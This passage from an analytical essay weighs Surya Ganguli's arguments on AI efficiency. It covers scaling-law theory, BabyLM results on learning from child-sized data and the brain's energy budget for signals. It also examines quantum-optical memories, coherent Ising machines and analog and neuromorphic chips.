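- Correlations between tokens weaken with distance. At a separation of $n$ tokens their strength falls as $n^{-\beta}$.
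- Context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that remains after $n$ tokens of context approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$.

A model can use a distant token only if the correlation stands out from sampling noise, which falls as $1/\sqrt{P}$ for $P$ training tokens. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $P^{-1/2}$ gives the longest usable context, $n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Putting that into the second relation gives the loss above its floor,

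$$L - L_\infty \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use context from further back in the text. The formula assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this of deep networks but not of shallow ones.

They tested it on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

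| Dataset | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Cut in excess loss from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

They then trained small transformers, the usual architecture of language models, on increasing amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the statistical error over most of the range. In a more demanding check, they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths using only $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the curves coincided. This is good evidence, with the small reservation that $\gamma$ has to come from a trained model because nobody can count every possible context directly.

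Ganguli said in the keynote that the theory matched experiments "in modern LLMs". The experiments used modern architectures, but their usable context was only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory extends that far. The theory also predicts only the slope of the curve, so two architectures with the same exponent could still need very different amounts of data to reach a given loss. Power laws may also have other causes. Cagnetta and colleagues cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which found power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data has no obvious power-law structure.

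If the theory is right, adjusting the details of a transformer shouldn't improve the exponent on the same text. That would take different text or a substantially different learning method. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, beat transformers on some artificial languages, so better methods may exist.

### Machine teaching

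Ganguli proposes changing how models learn. He writes that no child could learn from random sentences off the internet with the next word supplied each time. Adults arrange what children learn in a sensible order (a curriculum), and people pass on what is worth knowing in books and schools (social learning). Children also choose their own experiments (active learning). His 2018 essay describes babies who saw one toy seem to pass through a wall and another fail to fall. They pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. He wants a "science of machine teaching" built on these ways of learning.

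He adds that he teaches his son the procedure for a maths problem instead of showing him millions of examples. The comparison with training from scratch isn't quite fair, because the boy already knows a language. He is more like a trained model that reads the procedure in its prompt.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, comes close to a direct test. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set this year's limits at 100 million words in one main track and 10 million in another. Models may read the text ten times, which is more repetition than any child gets. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports these scores for models trained on 100 million words:

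| Test | Chance | Standard GPT-2 design | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Properties of concepts | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Keeping track of objects in boxes | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

So from as many words as a child gets, these models learn a good deal of grammar and very little else. Even their syntax generally stays below human level, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

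Curricula have had disappointing results, though they were again the most popular approach in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures and training objectives did best. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent benefit from ordering text by hand, for instance from short sentences to long ones. Letting the model's own progress determine the order, which is closer to Ganguli's active learning, does make a substantial difference. Training on speech addressed to children doesn't reliably help, and the 2025 winner among models limited to 10 million words used none.

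The evidence on social learning is more encouraging. In 2025 the organisers let small models learn from a larger model's feedback, and some entries beat the baseline, though scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, beat this year's multilingual baseline by 11 points, partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. They ranked first in that track when they submitted. This is a sort of machine teaching, but the large model was trained on vastly more than 100 million words, which the budget doesn't count. A child's teachers have also read a lot, but far fewer words than the large model was trained on.

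The challenge also bears on the objection about seeing. In 2024, no entry beat the organisers' baselines for learning from text and images together, and such models were still hard to train a year later. These results give Ganguli some support, although captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

### What scaling has reached

Besides calling scaling inefficient, Ganguli has said that AI lacks certain abilities. In October 2024 he said that it "doesn't yet do the deep logical reasoning that we can do". That was out of date by July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model solved five of the six problems, and every solution is a proof that takes a long chain of reasoning.

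In his 2026 *Dædalus* essay, Ganguli makes a different claim, writing after the passage on Newton and Einstein that "out of distribution" generalisation of this kind "remains uniquely human". Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on problems unlike those in the training data. If he means all such generalisation, the Olympiad results are evidence against the claim because the problems were new, although models can practise on many older problems of the same kind. He may mean only the invention of new theories of nature, which a contest with set questions doesn't test.

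Ganguli accepts that AI can prove theorems. The same essay describes how a language model can guess the next step of a proof while a checker verifies it, and could then learn from its own successes. This method needs no more human text, so it also offers a way around the shortage, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

None of this shows that scaling is efficient. A power law with a small exponent means that each improvement takes a large increase in data or computing, but it doesn't determine which abilities are out of reach. Sorscher and colleagues point out that small falls in loss can bring large gains on tasks. The Olympiad results show that systems built on data-hungry training can solve hard new problems, but not that more text alone would have been enough, since developers now add a great deal of further training after next-word prediction. The teenagers who win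 gold medals learn to solve such problems from perhaps a hundred-thousandth as many words.

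## How the brain spends energy, and the hardware Ganguli proposes

If slow and noisy parts save the brain energy, individual signals should use less of it. In his 2018 essay for Stanford HAI, Ganguli follows one bit through a neuron, using figures from the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin. The bit arrives as a packet of chemicals that drifts across the gap between two cells. It spreads through the receiving cell as a passive change in voltage, then runs down the cell's long output fibre (the axon) as a spike. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules. The last two columns are calculated by dividing his figures.

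| Signal | Distance | Speed | Energy | Energy per micrometre | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 20 nanometres | 1 mm/s | 2.3 fJ | 115 fJ | 20 microseconds |
| Passive voltage | 10 micrometres | 1 m/s | 23 fJ | 2.3 fJ | 10 microseconds |
| Spike | 1 centimetre | 100 m/s | 6,000 fJ | 0.6 fJ | 100 microseconds |

Ganguli takes these figures as evidence that the brain uses energy for speed only where it needs it. A chemical signal can be slow because it travels only 20 nanometres, but a spike has to be faster because it travels a centimetre.

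But the figures don't isolate the energy needed for speed, because the faster signals also travel farther. Per micrometre, the spike is the fastest signal and also uses the least energy, about 190 times less than the chemical one. The slow methods are also impractical over long distances, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A chemical that crosses 20 nanometres in 20 microseconds would need about two months to cross a centimetre. A better test of Ganguli's reading would compare fast and slow axons of the same length.

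The chemical signal uses about 800,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, and the spike about two billion times as much. By Cannell's figure for chip wiring, sending a bit one centimetre across a chip takes about 1,000 fJ, a sixth of the energy of a spike, though a spike also reaches about a thousand synapses. In his 2024 talk, Ganguli said that his group's work on receptors suggests biology can come "close to fundamental limits set by the laws of physics". That may be true of a receptor, but it doesn't follow that it is true of the whole brain, which also has to spend energy on these signals to pass on the receptor's reading.

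### The fly brain as an energy grid

Ganguli has also studied how the brain supplies its energy. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Kevin Mann, Stephane Deny, Ganguli and Thomas Clandinin imaged neural activity across the whole fruit fly brain together with ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the molecule that fuels most work inside cells. According to Ganguli, ATP levels rose when activity rose, even though active neurons consume it, and stayed high just long enough to power the activity expected next. He calls this predictive energy allocation.

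The rise in ATP is good evidence that supply more than keeps up with demand. It is harder to show that the brain predicts demand. A cell that made extra ATP for a while after every burst of firing would produce the same pattern, and it would seem to predict demand because active neurons are often active again soon afterwards. Stronger evidence of prediction would be ATP that rose before the activity, or that stayed high for longer when more activity was coming. Showing that the brain delivers the right amount would also require comparing the extra ATP with what the neurons went on to use. In his *Dædalus* essay, Ganguli writes of evidence for a "hypothesis", which seems fair, but in the keynote transcribed by Digital Watch, he said that his group had "discovered that the brain actually works like a smart energy grid".

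Other work supports the link between activity and ATP, but suggests that it varies. *Drosophila dendrites are resilient to adult-onset deficits in mitochondrial dynamics*, another fly study, found that two-second bursts of moving stripes triggered ATP responses in the branches of visual neurons. *Energy paradox in REM sleep*, a mouse study, found that brain activity and energy were tightly coupled, but differently during waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep. A rule found in flies may therefore not apply unchanged to mammals.

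Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain's total energy use is remarkably stable, whatever it is doing. Local supply could still shift within that total in the way Ganguli describes. They suggest that background activity during rest may do useful work that reduces the energy needed for active processing. An engineer who followed them would look for useful work for idle hardware to do, while one who followed Ganguli would try to cut the power to it. Savings from cutting power are limited, at least outside the chips themselves. By Google's figures for a median text prompt, removing all the overhead beyond the active chips would reduce energy use by a factor of 2.4.

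### Letting physics do the sum

Ganguli's more radical idea is to choose a physical process that already performs the computation. He says biology matches the computation "directly to the native physics of our universe". His example is addition. A digital chip adds two numbers with a circuit of transistors that works through them bit by bit and passes along the carries. In a neuron, the voltages from different inputs add because of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism.

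Adding the signals may take no extra energy, but supplying them does. A standard adder uses about 28 transistors per bit, so adding two 8-bit numbers takes a couple of hundred switches at most. At Cannell's 10^-17 joules per switch, the addition uses about 2 fJ before wiring, roughly what a neuron spends on receiving a single chemical signal. Fetching one 8-bit number from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 24,000 fJ, some 10,000 times as much as the addition. So the example is right about the physics, but it uses addition, which is one of the least energy-intensive things a digital chip does.

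The principle is more persuasive for complicated operations. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) cites an initial estimate that mimicking a human brain on digital machines would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The estimate draws on a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. It shows how much energy it takes to imitate one kind of physics with another. It doesn't show how much energy intelligence requires on a chip, because language models work without that biological detail.

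### A memory made of atoms and light

Ganguli wants to go beyond evolution as well as learn from it. He proposes "quantum neuromorphic computing", in which atoms replace neurons and photons, the particles of light, replace synapses. (Neuromorphic hardware is hardware whose physical behaviour imitates neurons and synapses.) The first example is a version of the Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982. It has $n$ neurons, each in one of two states, $s_i = \pm 1$, and a connection of strength $J_{ij}$ between every pair. Each pattern of states has an "energy",

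$$E = -\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j,$$

which is a score and has nothing to do with electricity use. Memories are patterns at the bottom of valleys in this score. Starting from a damaged pattern, the network flips neurons to lower the score until it reaches a valley, which restores the original if the damage was slight. The usual way of setting the connections can store about $0.14n$ patterns in a large network. With more than that, the landscape fills with exponentially many valleys that nobody intended, and physicists call the network a spin glass.

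In the theoretical paper *Enhancing associative memory recall and storage capacity using confocal cavity QED*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2020) found that atoms and light could make those unintended valleys useful. In a standard simulation, all flips that lower the score are equally likely. In the optical system, the flips that lower the score most happen fastest, so the network takes the steepest way down. Its path becomes more predictable, and each valley draws in more of the damaged patterns around it. This system illustrates matching much better than addition does. By the researchers' count, a computer needs on the order of $N^2$ operations to find the steepest flip among $N$ neurons, while the atoms find it by flipping at different rates.

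Marsh, Schuller and colleagues then built such a memory (*High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass*, 2025). They held small clouds of ultracold rubidium between two mirrors, mostly in networks of 4 to 16 clouds. Each cloud settles into one of two checkerboard patterns, and light bouncing between the mirrors connects every cloud to every other. Laser beams nudge the clouds towards a damaged pattern, the network evolves for about 8 milliseconds, and then a camera records the light that leaks out.

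A pattern counted as a memory if the network could usually recover it from a version with at least one neuron wrong. By this standard, networks of 16 clouds held 11.9 memories on average, compared with 3.6 for a simulated Hopfield network of the same size. The extra memories were more fragile, tolerating 2.1 wrong neurons on average in the network the team studied most closely, compared with 3.9 in the Hopfield model. When the team weakened the laser traps that hold the clouds in place, the same network went from 14 memories to 25. The light pushes loosely held clouds further out of position, which changes their connections and deepens the valley they are already in.

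This increases capacity, but a major limitation is that nobody chooses the memories, which are whatever valleys a given arrangement of clouds happens to have. The 2020 proposal works around this with an encoder that translates each new item into one of the network's existing patterns, and another step that translates it back.

The device also differs from the one Ganguli describes in his talks, where single atoms represent neurons and their electronic states represent firing. In the experiment, each neuron is a cloud of about 40,000 atoms, and its two states are patterns of motion. Ganguli credits "quantum dynamics" for the better memory, but the 2020 analysis of recall is semiclassical, and the 2025 paper presents a "quantum associative memory" as a possibility for future work.

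More capacity doesn't imply less energy use. Suppose, for illustration, that the lasers, vacuum pumps and electronics drew one kilowatt in total. A recall lasting 8 milliseconds would use 8 joules, not counting the energy for cooling fresh clouds before every run. A digital chip could do the same recall in a few thousand operations, using a few billionths of a joule at a trillion operations per joule. The chip's work grows roughly as $N^2$, so if the optical system's power stayed the same at any size, the two would use equal energy at somewhere between 700,000 and a million neurons. The 2020 paper gives about a thousand as feasible with current technology. It would be unfair to judge a laboratory prototype by its energy use, but it isn't evidence of energy efficiency either.

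### An optimiser made of light

Ganguli's other example, the coherent Ising machine, looks for good solutions to problems such as planning a travelling salesman's route. Many such problems come down to choosing $N$ values of $\pm 1$ that minimise a score like the Hopfield network's. In the machine, each value is the state of a small optical oscillator, which at high laser power has to settle into one of two opposite phases. The machine's own score is

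$$E(x,a) = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i^4}{4} - \frac{a x_i^2}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the oscillator's amplitude and $a$ depends on the laser gain. When $a$ is very negative, every $x_i$ sits at zero. As the operator slowly raises the gain, the first sum pushes each $x_i$ towards $+\sqrt{a}$ or $-\sqrt{a}$, and its final sign gives the answer.

*The geometry and dynamics of annealed optimization in the coherent Ising machine* (Ghimenti, Sriram and colleagues, 2025) studies this process with statistical physics and simulations of 5,000 oscillators. At intermediate gain, some amplitudes are still near zero and can easily change sign, so the solution improves in sudden steps. The simulated machine passes beneath exponentially many poor solutions without getting stuck in them. Once the gain is high enough that every oscillator has settled into one phase,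 raising it further does not improve the solution. In one reported case, the final score per oscillator was -1.72, against a theoretical best of about -1.83. In another, it matched the best to two decimal places.

These results explain how the machine works and when to stop raising the gain, but they don't show that it beats a computer. The machine found better solutions than a quick approximate method based on a single eigenvector of the connection matrix, but that method is easy to beat. Ghimenti and colleagues cite a digital algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best solution for one of the two kinds of problem they studied. Their simulations also solved the machine's equations numerically, so an ordinary chip can use the same method. A lower "energy" in the formula doesn't show whether doing this with light takes less electricity.

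Ganguli has called these machines "quantum optimizers" made entirely of photons, but *Coherent Ising machines*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote with Yamamoto, Leleu and others, leaves open whether quantum effects are decisive in current prototypes. The large machines at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT also connect their oscillators by measurement and feedback, which requires electronics. The paper also describes a "serious drawback" of analog hardware. The oscillators can have unequal amplitudes, so the machine may lower the score it is minimizing by adjusting those amplitudes and settle on a wrong answer to the original problem. The paper's remedy is a feedback loop that detects and corrects the inequality.

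### Analog and neuromorphic chips

Matching computation to physics doesn't require lasers or ultracold atoms. An analog chip can store a network's connection strengths as electrical conductances $G_{ij}$ in a grid. When the chip applies voltages $V_j$ to the columns, the current in each row is

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij} V_j,$$

so Ohm's law does the multiplications and the currents add up by themselves. The connection strengths never leave the grid, which avoids the data movement that uses so much of a GPU's energy.

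Signals must be converted at the edges of the analog grid because the rest of the computer is digital. A grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns does $n^2$ multiplications for about $2n$ conversions. If each conversion takes energy $c$, this adds $2c/n$ to the energy of each multiplication. The added energy is small for large grids, but they also sum more terms, so keeping the same precision requires finer converters that use more energy. The atom memory is an extreme case of this problem. To read 16 two-way states, Marsh and colleagues photograph the light, filter the image and fit it to a mathematical model of the cavity.

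Noise is the other standard objection. Averaging over four noisy devices halves the random error, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many devices, and going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as many. Neural networks can often work at low precision, which makes them better suited to analog hardware than most software. But low precision can cause errors that use more energy than it saves, as it did for the 4-bit model on the database query. Noise also limits the atom memory. In simulations, removing the noise in its input beams raised its capacity two- to threefold.

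Digital chips also keep improving. The arithmetic they do per joule has increased 150-fold since 2016, doubling roughly every 17 months. At that pace, a new device with a hundredfold advantage over today's chips would have no advantage left if it took ten years to reach the market. Some alternatives may take longer. Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022) describes a plan by the bioengineer Kwabena Boahen to build chips that imitate dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. He acknowledges that this might take about as long as quantum computing, which had not produced a practically useful machine after forty years.

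Boahen attributes the energy problem to wires rather than bit flips. Longer wires use more energy, and stacking transistors to shorten the wires traps heat. He proposes sending fewer signals that each carry more information. In his model, a stretch of dendrite responds only when particular neurons fire in a particular order, so a single response can represent a number with several digits. He shares some of Ganguli's dissatisfaction with binary, which engineers adopted when computers ran on unreliable vacuum tubes and fewer tubes meant fewer failures.

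Some neuromorphic chips already copy the brain's sparing use of signals while remaining digital. Chiel and colleagues point to Intel's Loihi 2, whose artificial neurons communicate in spikes, and to SpiNNcloud's machines, which connect nearby neurons densely and distant ones sparsely. They reproduce an argument that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a GPU but only in proportion to that number in a brain. If sparse signalling accounts for most of the brain's advantage, digital computation itself is not the main reason GPUs use more energy. A fair test of these chips would compare the total energy needed to finish a task at equal accuracy, including the energy used for memory, conversion and cooling.

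Toyoizumi and colleagues trace the brain's efficiency to its architecture, signalling and learning algorithms. They want engineers to borrow principles from the brain without copying biology for its own sake. Their case doesn't depend on any one kind of hardware, and much of what they propose could run on digital chips. In his 2018 essay, Ganguli suggests that chips could learn with far less communication if neuroscientists worked out the local rule by which synapses learn. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends error signals back through the whole network, whereas a synapse can use only what is physically present around it.

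### Redesigning from electrons to algorithms

Ganguli expects AI to help with the redesign "from electrons to algorithms". In his *Dædalus* essay, he imagines giving an AI system a computational goal and having it search for both the steps of the computation and the physical states to carry them out, perhaps in new materials. Engineers now tend to build general-purpose digital machines, or to start with a fixed device, such as one type of qubit, and design the computation around it. He thinks searching for both together could produce special-purpose devices of "unprecedented speed and energy efficiency".

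The space of possible designs is too large for people to search unaided. But feedback on a new device would be far slower than feedback on a proof, which a computer can check in moments, because the device needs an accurate simulation or a working prototype. Specialisation is also risky, because a device that does one computation very well may be useless a few years later if the algorithms change, whereas a GPU can run whatever replaces today's models.

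Ganguli wants this research to be done openly, with more public money. In the 2024 talk, he argued that universities are free of quarterly earnings reports and corporate lawyers, can combine more disciplines than any one company, and exist to share what they learn. At the time, he was helping to set up a centre for the science of intelligence at Stanford. In the 2026 keynote, he added that past academic research laid the foundation for today's AI, though he also announced a start-up, Metamorphic, which will build digital models of the primate brain.

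Ganguli's argument is strongest for hardware that is decades from a product, since few companies will wait that long. The atom-photon memory, for example, came out of a university laboratory with funding from the US Army Research Office. The coherent Ising machine supports his argument less well, because a company, NTT, built the large prototypes and its researchers published openly, with Ganguli as a co-author.
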